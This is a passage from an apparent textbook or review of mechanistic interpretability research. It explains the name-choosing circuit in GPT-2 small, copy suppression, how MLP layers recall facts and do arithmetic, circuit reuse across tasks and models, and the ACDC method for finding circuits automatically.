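To find the heads that put the answer into the logits, Wang and colleagues patched the path from each of the 144 heads to the final stream at the last "to". Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer.head, both counted from zero) lowered the logit difference a lot, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it.

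The grid shows that these heads matter but not what they do. The first hint was that the three helpful heads put 59% of their attention on the right name on average. Wang and colleagues then compared attention with output over 500 prompts. The more a head attended to a name, the further its output pointed along that name's column of the unembedding, with a correlation above 0.81. So the heads seemed to copy whichever name they attended to.

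That could still have been specific to these prompts, so Wang and colleagues tested the weights more directly. They multiplied the residual stream at a name, taken after the first MLP layer, by a head's OV matrix, which gives what the head would write if it attended only to that name. They decoded the result with the final normalisation and the unembedding, and counted how often the name was among the top five tokens. This "copy score" was above 95% for all three heads and below 20% for an average head. They called the three heads Name Movers.

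The copy score applies the logit lens to the output a head would produce in an idealised case. Path patching located the Name Movers, but decoding into tokens justified their name. Path patching also located heads 10.7 and 11.10. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the OV matrix, these heads scored 98%, against 12% for an average head. They therefore lower the logit of whichever name they attend to, which is why they are called Negative Name Movers. Wang and colleagues speculated that such heads help the model hedge, because training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

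### Heads that steer the Name Movers

If a Name Mover copies whatever it attends to, the model's choice depends on what makes the head attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Earlier heads could influence this through the Name Mover's queries or keys. Wang and colleagues thought the keys were unlikely to matter much, because "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that the residual stream there probably holds little information about the task. So they patched the paths from each earlier head to the Name Movers' queries at the last "to". Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 had the largest effects.

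Patching all four heads at once made the Name Movers attend less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". The four heads must normally keep the Name Movers' attention away from John, the subject of "gave", so Wang and colleagues called them S-Inhibition heads. These heads put about half their own attention on the second "John".

Decoding these heads' output into tokens is less useful because the output matters through its effect on other heads' queries, so the useful part doesn't have to correspond to any word. Wang and colleagues considered two signals it might contain. A token signal would mean "avoid John", and a position signal would mean "avoid the place where John first appeared". To separate them, they built prompts in which only one signal had changed, copied the S-Inhibition heads' outputs from those prompts into the original run, and let the change affect all later heads.

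For example, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" has the same repeated name as the original, but John now comes first. Outputs from this prompt carry the right token signal and a position signal that points at Mary's place. Copying them in lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". The full results were:

| | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
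|---|---|---|
| Original token signal | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Token signal for a random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted token signal | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these numbers with an average error of 7% of the baseline:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

Each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the inverted one, and the token variable is 0 for a random name. The position signal has more than twice the effect of the token signal. Together, the two signals account for the whole average difference between the Name Movers' attention to the right name and to the first "John".

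### Where the position signal comes from

The S-Inhibition heads carry information about where the first "John" is, but they attend to the second one, so some earlier head must have moved that information there. To find out which heads did this, Wang and colleagues patched the paths from heads at the second "John" to the S-Inhibition heads' values, and again found four heads.

Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" back to the first, so they are called Duplicate Token heads. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to the token after the first "John", "went", as induction heads do. Induction heads rely on previous-token heads, so Wang and colleagues looked for these by patching paths to the induction heads' keys at "went", and found heads 2.2 and 4.11.

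Wang and colleagues checked these labels outside the task by giving the model 100 random tokens twice in a row. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads did, and 0.1 and 3.0 attended strongly to a token's earlier copy. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attended to the token after the earlier copy and raised its logit, a check that again uses the unembedding. In the name task, though, copying "went" wouldn't help. The later heads instead use a pointer to the first "John" from 5.5 and 6.9, and the researchers didn't work out how those two heads produce it.

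The researchers tested whether the position signal comes from the Duplicate Token and induction heads. Patching in these heads' outputs from prompts with a changed position signal lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect. The token signal must therefore reach the S-Inhibition heads some other way. They most likely read it directly from the second "John", which they already attend to.

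The table shows the whole circuit on the example sentence:

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attend mainly to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | position signal |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | position signal |
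| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last "to" | second "John" | steer Name Movers away from John |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last "to" | "Mary" | raise "Mary" |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | last "to" | "Mary" | lower "Mary" |
| Backup Name Mover | eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | last "to" | varies | mostly replace missing Name Movers |

Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 are weaker cases. They affect the S-Inhibition heads' keys instead of their values, and their attention is more diffuse.

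### Backup heads

Patching one path at a time can't show how a head would behave if another were removed. Most classes of heads had several members, so Wang and colleagues wanted to check whether they had missed any Name Movers. They removed all three known ones together, and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

Wang and colleagues repeated the first path patching experiment on the damaged model. Heads that had barely contributed before now produced most of the answer, and head 10.7 had switched from lowering the logit difference to raising it. They picked eight heads that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a threshold they admit is arbitrary, and called them Backup Name Movers. Only four behave much like ordinary Name Movers. Two attend to both names equally and copy both, and two attend mostly to "John".

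Wang and colleagues guessed that backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, which encourages the model to work without them. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) doubt that backups switch on at all. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, they found that seven of the ten heads they could test in this circuit already work against the Name Movers' signal in the intact model, so removing that signal merely releases them.

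### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only the heads in C work normally and all the others are mean-ablated. M is the full model, and C∖K is the circuit C without the heads in some set K.

The simplest test is faithfulness, which asks for a small gap between the circuit and the model:

|F(M) − F(C)|

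The 26 heads leave a gap of 0.46, so they recover 87% of the model's 3.56.

A circuit can pass this test and still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, and needs only one of them. Say F is 3 if at least one is intact and 0 if neither is. Then C₁ alone is perfectly faithful, since 3 − 3 = 0, although the model also uses C₂. Completeness catches the omission by asking that the circuit and the model respond alike to damage. For every set K of heads in C,

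|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small. If C and K are both C₁, nothing is left of the circuit, but the model still has C₂, and the score is |0 − 3| = 3.

Minimality guards against padding the circuit with useless heads. For every head v in C there must be some set K of other heads in C such that the score

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

is high, as Wang and colleagues define it. The set K is there because of redundancy. In a circuit made of both C₁ and C₂, removing one head from C₁ changes nothing while C₂ is intact. Remove C₂ first, and the same head makes a difference of 3.

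A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test completeness on all of them. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes, and every score was small. They then used a greedy search for bad cases, which repeatedly draws ten of the remaining heads at random and adds to K the one that raises the score most. The search found scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. One such set consisted of 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2. Sets like this mix heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the heads had in common. The high scores show that the circuit leaves out something that matters when these heads are removed.

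All 26 heads passed the minimality test, though some only narrowly. For example, removing head 8.10 after the other three S-Inhibition heads lowers F from 1.01 to 0.24, but for two of the backup heads the change is only 0.04, or about 1% of the model's logit difference. The score also ignores the direction of the change. In the published figures, removing the Name Mover 9.6 after 9.9 and 10.0 raises F from 1.91 to 2.11. This counts as a pass, but an increase in F does not clearly show that the circuit needs 9.6 to write the answer.

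For comparison, Wang and colleagues tested a naive circuit of 13 heads that left out the backups, the negative heads and the three weaker cases. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so it looked better on faithfulness alone, a score whose meaning researchers later disputed. But tests with random subsets of heads and whole classes were enough to show that the naive circuit was incomplete. The greedy search was about equally effective at exposing incompleteness in both circuits.

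### Fooling the model with a second Mary

If GPT-2 small finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating the right name as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives her something. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%.

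An extra sentence might have made the model less accurate whatever it was about, so Wang and colleagues also tried one about John. That made the task slightly easier, with a logit difference of 3.64 and an error rate of 0.4%. This control makes the test a success for their account, because the same kind of sentence helps or hurts depending on whose name it repeats. The success is modest, as they acknowledge, because anyone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. The S-Inhibition heads also attend to the extra "Mary", which the original analysis doesn't cover.

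### What the circuit leaves out

The circuit includes no MLP layers, but the MLP layers ran normally in these tests, so the 87% belongs to the 26 heads together with all twelve MLP layers. Removing the first MLP layer reverses the sign of the logit difference. Removing any one of the other eleven has little effect, but removing all eleven together lowers the logit difference to −1.1. Wang and colleagues left explaining these effects to later work. They also couldn't explain why the S-Inhibition heads attend to the second "John". In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, they again found a few heads with large direct effects on the logits, but not all of these heads attended to the names.

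The researchers thought one of the most interesting open questions was what information the position signal carried. Adding text to the start of the prompts had barely changed the logit difference, from 3.56 to 3.57, so the signal couldn't be an absolute position. They expected it to be mostly the distance between the two occurrences of "John", which that test hadn't varied.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found a different answer in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They trained one on the attention output of each layer of GPT-2 small, then removed the features in layer 5 one at a time. Three features clearly affected the logit difference, and all three responded to repeated tokens that had earlier appeared just before or after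 the word "and". This suggested that the signal in "Mary and John" is that the repeated name came after "and".

They confirmed it with ordinary patching at the second name, in the two layers that contain the induction heads. The replacement outputs came from prompts with different names, extra text at the start and extra text between the two occurrences of the repeated name. Only the name's position before or after "and" stayed the same, and 93% of the logit difference remained, on a scale where removing the outputs entirely counts as zero. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", 43% remained. The second result is also evidence against a general label such as "second name in the sentence", which shouldn't depend on the word between the names.

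### Copy suppression

It seemed strange that training would produce the negative heads until *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined head 10.7 on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love", a word already in the prompt. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". In the name task, the Name Movers predict "Mary", which is also in the prompt, so 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. The head suppresses copying in general, even in this task, where the copied word happens to be the right answer.

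McDougall and colleagues found both halves of this mechanism in the head's weights. For the OV matrix, they passed every token in the vocabulary through the first MLP layer, the head and the unembedding. In 84.7% of cases, the input token was among the ten whose logits fell the most. For the QK matrix, they used a token's unembedding column as the query, to represent a prediction of that token, and compared it with keys for all tokens. The token's own key was the best match 95.7% of the time. The pattern was different when the query represented a token the model had read instead of one it was predicting. This suggests that the head wasn't just matching similar tokens, which was a possible explanation because GPT-2 uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding.

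They then measured how much of the head's behaviour this explains. They kept only the part of its output that lowers the logit of the attended token, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the logit lens ranked as most strongly predicted at that point. They replaced the rest with averages and computed

share explained = 1 − (KL with only copy suppression kept) / (KL with the head's direct effect removed)

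where each KL divergence is measured from the model's normal predictions. The share was 76.9%. It covers only the head's direct effect on the output, which is most of what the head contributes on this text. The account also doesn't predict exactly when, or how strongly, the head will suppress a given word.

This explains why head 10.7 stopped lowering the right name's score when Wang and colleagues removed the Name Movers, since there was much less of a prediction to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation in this task to the two negative heads. Much of the rest comes from backup heads, which attend less to a name when the Name Movers are copying it, so removing the Name Movers makes them attend to it more.

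Decoding into tokens does little to explain what the backups respond to. McDougall and colleagues removed the right name's unembedding direction from what the Name Movers pass on to the backups' queries, and most backups hardly changed. They must be responding to something else that the Name Movers write. Dropout probably isn't the whole explanation for compensation, because McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident. This fits Wang and colleagues' guess about hedging, though it may be a side effect of suppressing copies.

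### One circuit or several

Wang and colleagues averaged over all their templates and both orders of the names, which could hide differences between prompts. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method starts from a head that attends to some token and finds which small parts of earlier components' outputs make it do so. GPT-2 small's circuits fell cleanly into two groups, depending on whether the right name came first or second, and the template's wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the wording mattered more than the order.

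The two groups share many components and signals, but the Name Mover 9.9 receives very different signals in each. When the right name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal labelled "second item in a parallel pair". The S-Inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the last "to", and 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match. When the right name comes first, the signals' labels are vaguer and refer to repeated or parallel structure. A language model wrote the labels, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive, but they agree with what Kissane and colleagues found about "and" by other means.

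Averages can also hide prompts on which the model fails. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* tests GPT-2 small on all nine million prompts that can be made from the original names, places and objects when the right name comes second. The model doesn't reliably do the task for a noticeable share of the names, including Lisa.

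## 2021 to 2025: facts, arithmetic and the MLP layers

The name-choosing circuit includes only attention heads, which suits a task whose answer is already in the prompt. To complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" or "226 − 68 =", a model has to produce an answer that isn't in the prompt, and the MLP layers do much of the recall and arithmetic this requires.

### Neurons as keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the output of an MLP layer as a sum over its neurons:

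MLP(x) = Σ over neurons i of f(x · k_i) × v_i

Here x is the layer's input, f is the curved function, k_i holds neuron i's input weights and v_i holds its output weights. They called k_i a key and v_i a value, by analogy with a memory that returns a stored value when the input matches a key. (These aren't the keys and values of attention heads.) The prompt determines only how much of the value the neuron adds to the stream, not the value itself.

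To find out what the keys match, the researchers sampled ten neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. Graduate students then looked at the 25 training passages that activated each neuron most. The students found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons, though a pattern needed to appear in only three of the 25 passages to count. In the lower layers the passages often ended in the same word, such as "substitutes", while in the upper layers they more often shared a topic, such as television shows. Because the students saw only the strongest activations, we can learn little from this result about what a neuron does the rest of the time.

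Researchers can interpret a value by multiplying it by the unembedding, as in direct logit attribution. For example, one neuron in layer 15 responds to "But when bees and wasps resemble", and its value promotes "each", the next word in the text. But in layers 1 to 10, a value's top token was almost never the word that followed its neuron's top passage. In higher layers, the two matched at most 3.5% of the time. They would match 0.0004% of the time by chance.

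A value may instead promote a group of related words. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, give an example from GPT-2 small whose top tokens include "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers" and "sushi". If the neuron's activation is m, adding m × v_i to the stream multiplies the probability of each token w by

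e^(m × v_i · u_w)

before the softmax rescales the total to one (u_w is the token's column of W_U, and the formula ignores normalisation). Annotators looked for patterns among the top 30 tokens of 120 values from GPT-2 small. They could connect 37% of the tokens to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors of similar size. In the Wikipedia model the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%. These are shares of tokens, not of neurons, and probably too low, since it is hard to spot a pattern in a list of word fragments without context.

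Decoding a whole layer's output works less well. The annotators could connect only 11.8% of the output's top tokens in GPT-2 to a concept, leaving out punctuation and very common words. Hundreds of neurons are usually active at once, and in the Wikipedia model the layer's top token differed from every individual neuron's top token at least 68% of the time.

The decoded words can predict what a value does when someone forces its neuron on. Geva and colleagues chose ten values in GPT-2 that promote words such as "safe" and "thank" and set their activations to 3. On prompts that tend to produce toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though the model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The experiment doesn't show how the model normally uses these values.

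*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) supports this approach, reporting that the neurons' own keys and values are almost as easy to interpret as features from a separately trained dictionary. The approach still has limits. Even in the transformer that Oskin built to be legible, only about half of the MLP units write output that decodes to a category of words. The rest mostly carry abstract concepts that no obvious word describes.

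### Three steps to recall a fact

Causal tracing had suggested that the MLP layers at the subject's last token were important for recalling facts. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out how information gets from there to the answer. They used about 1,200 prompts for each of two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models correctly continue with "Apple".

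They first blocked attention between chosen positions by setting the attention scores to minus infinity, which made the weights zero. They did this in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Stopping the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Stopping it from attending to the other words, here "is owned by", in earlier layers lowered the probability by 35% to 45%. So information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject does.

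Next they applied the logit lens to the stream at the subject's last token. For "Iron Man", layer 40 of GPT-2 XL gave words like "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". To test this across subjects, they measured the share of the lens's top 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Setting ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at this position reduced the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. The early MLP layers therefore seem to add many facts about the subject, whether or not the prompt asks for them.

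Finally, attention heads at the last position extract the fact that completes the prompt. In 68.2% of prompts, the output of at least one attention layer there decoded to the model's answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's stream when the heads extracted it, so they weren't just copying the most prominent word. In 30.2% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL, the weights of a single head also mapped one of the subject's tokens to the answer. Some factual knowledge therefore appears to be in the attention heads as well as the MLP layers.

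The evidence for the order of the steps is strong because it comes from interventions. The evidence for what the subject's stream contains is weaker because it relies on the logit lens, which works badly in early layers. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the lens's unreliability can't explain the whole rise, which continues in the last few layers, where the lens is more reliable. Their account also leaves out the nearly one-third of prompts in which, by their test, no attention layer extracted the answer. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes recall as several independent mechanisms whose effects add up, which would explain why no single route accounts for every prompt.

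### Looking up an athlete's sport

None of this explains how MLP weights turn a name into facts. In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to find out by studying how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They used 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players whose sport the model identified correctly.

Most of the circuit was simple. Head 16.20 attends to the last token of the name and reads the sport from the residual stream there. The Google DeepMind team multiplied the head's OV matrix by the unembedding columns for the three sports and used the result as a classifier at that position. The classifier replaced everything from layer 16 on and was right for 98% of the athletes. The sport was readable with about 90% accuracy by layer 6, and the text before the name made little difference. For two-token names, the team reduced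 the first two layers to a sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. That left only five MLP layers, 2 to 6, to explain, and the reduced model still got 86% right.

These layers can't simply add up evidence from the two names. Suppose each name contributed a fixed amount to a basketball score. Then

score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

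so two high scores for the real players would force a high score for at least one of the made-up names. The layers have to detect the combination. A neuron can act as an AND gate for the two names by computing max(0, michael + jordan − 1), where each variable is 1 if that name is present and 0 otherwise.

The Google DeepMind team first considered whether many neurons do this independently, each for a different set of athletes. Their outputs would agree on the right sport, and their mistakes would mostly cancel out. In that case the five layers wouldn't need each other's outputs, but cutting the connections between them hurt performance. The same neurons should also matter for every fact about an athlete, since every fact depends on recognising the same name. But across nine facts about Michael Jordan, different facts mostly depended on different neurons.

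A further test measured how strongly a neuron responds to the combination of names:

excess = E(both names) − E(first name only) − E(surname only) + E(neither)

where E is the neuron's average activation. The excess is 1 for an AND gate, 0 for a plain sum and −1 for an OR gate. By comparing its value before and after each neuron's curved function, the team could see where the AND was computed. In the median case, the neurons that wrote directly to head 16.20 computed only about 23% of the effect themselves. Earlier neurons had already done the rest.

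The alternative was that the early layers scramble each name into a nearly unique vector, like a hash function, and later layers look up the sport for that vector. If so, a classifier trained on the stream shouldn't be able to find the sport until the lookup starts. But its accuracy was already 50% on the summed name vectors, compared with 33% for guessing, and it rose fairly smoothly, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. The MLP layers did break up the additive structure of the names more than layers with shuffled weights did, which was some evidence for scrambling. The team concluded that the strict version of the hypothesis was false, but that a looser one might be partly true and was very hard to refute.

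One neuron in layer 5 was easier to describe. It was more active for a baseball player than for an athlete from another sport 89% of the time, and replacing its activation with an average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But on Wikipedia text it also responded to "External" in the heading "External Links".

The team thought it had mostly failed at its main goal. It suggested treating these layers as a lookup table, with output worth studying but inner workings that may have no simpler description. This makes sense for arbitrary facts, because nothing about the name "Tim Duncan" implies basketball, so there is no rule to learn and the layers may have no meaningful intermediate steps. However, the team studied only 1,500 facts in layers with about 50,000 neurons, so it couldn't rule out a structure that would show up with more facts.

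In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) build such a memory instead of taking one apart. They give a formula for MLP weights that store a chosen set of facts without training, at the best rate that information theory allows. A transformer can use the resulting layer to recall facts. A compact lookup table can therefore have an understandable design, but a trained model might not use the same one.

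### Greater-than in GPT-2

Comparing numbers does have a rule, so there is more to find. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". GPT-2 splits most such years into two tokens, so its next token should be a two-digit number above 32. They measured the total probability of the valid endings minus that of the invalid ones:

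probability difference = Σ over y > 32 of p(y) − Σ over y ≤ 32 of p(y)

Over 10,000 sentences with different nouns and years, the average was 81.7%.

For path patching, they replaced the start year with one ending in 01. A component that receives this year should favour almost every ending, including the wrong ones. The largest direct effects came from MLP layers 8 to 11 at the last position. These layers have no direct access to the start year, so the researchers traced the paths into them and found seven attention heads that supply it. Two of these heads, 5.5 and 6.9, are also induction heads in the name-choosing circuit.

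The logit lens showed that each head mostly raises the logit of the start year itself, here "32", which gives the MLP layers the number to compare with. MLP layers 9 and 10 raise the logits of the years above it, and layer 11 favours roughly the next 50 years. Layer 8 affects the output mainly through the later layers. Blocking its direct path to the logits lowered performance by 14%, while blocking its paths through the other MLP layers lowered it by 39%.

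The researchers then gave the real start year only to the paths in the circuit, and the year ending in 01 to the rest of the model. The probability difference was 72.7%, about nine-tenths of the original. When they swapped the two inputs, it was −36.6%, so the circuit is largely sufficient and necessary for the task.

The key-value formula explains why no single neuron in these layers can do the comparison. A neuron's value always favours the same years, and the start year only changes its strength. But the ten most important of the 3,072 neurons in layer 10 add up to a rough version of greater-than, and including more neurons makes the cutoff sharper. (Researchers later rebuilt this circuit from learned features.)

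Hanna and colleagues also checked whether the circuit works on other prompts. It recovered 88.9% of the model's performance on price ranges, such as a luxury good costing from "$ 1732 to $ 17". On lists of increasing years it recovered only 67.8%, but adding one more MLP layer and two heads raised this to 90.3%. The circuit also operates on some prompts where a later year is wrong. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 still predicts a later year, using the same components. GPT-2 completes "1732 is smaller than 17" with "32", but uses different components to do so.

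These mistakes suggest that GPT-2 hasn't learned a general concept of order. The stream arranges the start years in numerical order, but when Hanna and colleagues removed the linearly readable year information from the heads' outputs, the probability difference fell only from 81.7% to 64.7%. They place the mechanism between memorisation and a general method, because the MLP layers could store which years follow each start year.

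### Two accounts of addition

Larger models can add, which led to a more direct disagreement about what their MLP layers compute. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that models use a "bag of heuristics", meaning many simple rules that each favour a set of plausible answers. Suppose that for 226 − 68 one neuron favours results from 150 to 180, another favours 140 to 160, and a third favours numbers ending in 8. Only 158 fits all three rules.

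They studied two Llama 3 models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and described Llama 3 8B in most detail. Using activation patching, they found a few attention heads that copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. This circuit kept 96% of the model's performance on their measure when they replaced everything outside it with average activations. It still worked well with only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total.

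Many of these neurons show a clear pattern when their activation is plotted against the two numbers. One is highly active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and its value promotes answers in that range. Others respond to only one of the numbers, and their values seem to carry information for later layers. An automatic procedure compared neurons with a list of rules describing such patterns and classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator. It counted a match when the prompts that activated a neuron overlapped at least 60% with those the rule predicted, so the rules describe the neurons only approximately.

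Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a single method instead. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. In their account, the stream represents a number a by nine quantities:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each cosine and sine pair gives the position of the number a on a circle that repeats every T steps. Combining a circle with the straight line for a itself makes a helix. On the circle for T = 10, each step is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. Adding the angles gives 432 degrees, which is the same position as 72 degrees. That is the position of 2, the last digit of 7 + 5 = 12. The circle for T = 100 gives the last two digits in the same way, and the straight line gives the overall size. Researchers call this the Clock algorithm, a name from work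 on small models, because it resembles turning the hand of a clock.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers patched the stream at the first number, inserting only the part that the helix describes, and measured how much this raised the right answer's logit. For comparison, they also patched in the full stream and, separately, only the part of it along the nine directions in which it varies most.

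| Task | Full stream | Nine main directions | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| whether a is odd or even | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| x in x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

This is good evidence that the helix captures most of what GPT-J uses for addition and subtraction, but it captures less for three of the other tasks.

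According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for a and b to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and later MLP layers convert that helix into logits. At some layers, a nine-quantity helix for a + b described the last position's stream better than the stream's 27 main directions did.

That last result is weaker evidence for the Clock algorithm than it may seem, because any method that finds the sum will produce a stream that depends on a + b. A bag of heuristics might produce much the same helix, since a neuron that favours answers ending in 8, for example, follows a cycle of length 10. The helix describes what the stream holds before and after the MLP layers, while the heuristics describe what individual neurons do in between. Nikankin and colleagues themselves accept that periodic features are part of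 the mechanism.

The disagreement is over whether the neurons' rules are unrelated or are parts of one calculation. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference between models doesn't explain it. The helix describes the input the neurons receive, while the heuristics more directly explain how the neurons produce an answer. Establishing the Clock algorithm would also require showing how the neurons combine the two angles.

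### From one task or model to another

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found considerable overlap between the circuits for two tasks, which suggests that researchers may not have to start again with each new task. They reproduced the name-choosing circuit in GPT-2 medium and compared it with the circuit for a task that lists coloured objects and asks for the colour of one. About 78% of the heads were the same. The model answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, but accuracy rose to 93.7% when the researchers adjusted four heads in the middle layers to act as they do in the name task. This is stronger evidence of reuse than the overlap alone, because the researchers used what they knew about one circuit to correct the other.

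Findings carry over less reliably between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early MLP layers are important for recalling facts in GPT-type models, but found that attention plays the larger role in Qwen models.

Size was a separate concern, because most circuits came from models with fewer than ten billion parameters. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, gives the right letter in multiple-choice questions once it has identified the right answer. Logit attribution, attention patterns and activation patching all worked at this size, and identified a small set of heads and MLP layers that write the answer. Some of the heads attend to the correct letter and copy it.

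Explaining why those heads select that letter was harder. On ordinary questions, the researchers could reduce the heads' queries, keys and values to a few dimensions without hurting performance. The queries and keys seemed to represent an item's place in a list, such as "second option". But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, list position explained only part of what the heads did.

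## 2023 to 2026: finding circuits automatically

Tracing the name-choosing circuit by hand took several rounds of path patching, and after each round someone had to decide which heads mattered and which of their inputs to examine next. Even GPT-2 small has 11,611 edges, or 32,491 if each head's query, key and value inputs are treated as separate, and each test takes at least one run of the model. Larger models have more edges and take longer to run.

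In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) divided the work of earlier circuit papers into three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, along with prompts and a metric for it. Next they choose the units, such as attention heads and MLP layers. Then they patch repeatedly to remove every connection the behaviour doesn't need. Conmy and colleagues automated the third step. Most later methods also automate it, and they differ mainly in how they estimate what a connection contributes.

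### Cutting one edge at a time

Conmy and colleagues called their main algorithm ACDC, for Automatic Circuit Discovery. To cut an edge, it gives the receiving component the sender's output from a corrupted prompt and leaves the receiver's other inputs alone. The search works back from the output:

1. Take the whole graph as the candidate circuit, and list its components from last to first.
2. At the next component on the list, cut one incoming edge and run the candidate on the clean prompts.
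3. Measure how much further this moves the predictions from those of the full model:

   increase = KL(model ‖ candidate without the edge) − KL(model ‖ candidate)

4. If the increase is below a threshold τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.
5. Do the same for the component's other incoming edges, then move to the next component.

A component that has lost all its outgoing edges can't affect the output, so its inputs no longer matter. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit.

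Because each cut is permanent, the order of the tests can change the result. In the OR gate from the discussion of patching, either A or B is enough. If ACDC cuts A first, the behaviour doesn't change, so A stays out. Cutting B then breaks the behaviour, so ACDC keeps B. If it had tested B first, it would have kept A instead. Either way, the circuit contains only one of the two components that the model can use, which is a problem in models with backup heads.

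ACDC took eight minutes on one GPU to analyse the name-choosing task, with the threshold τ at 0.0575 and a coarser graph that didn't separate queries, keys and values. It returned nine heads, all among the 26 in the published circuit. It included the Negative Name Movers only at a much lower threshold, in a circuit of 443 edges that also contained heads Wang and colleagues hadn't reported. On the greater-than task, ACDC selected 68 edges, all in the circuit researchers had found by hand.

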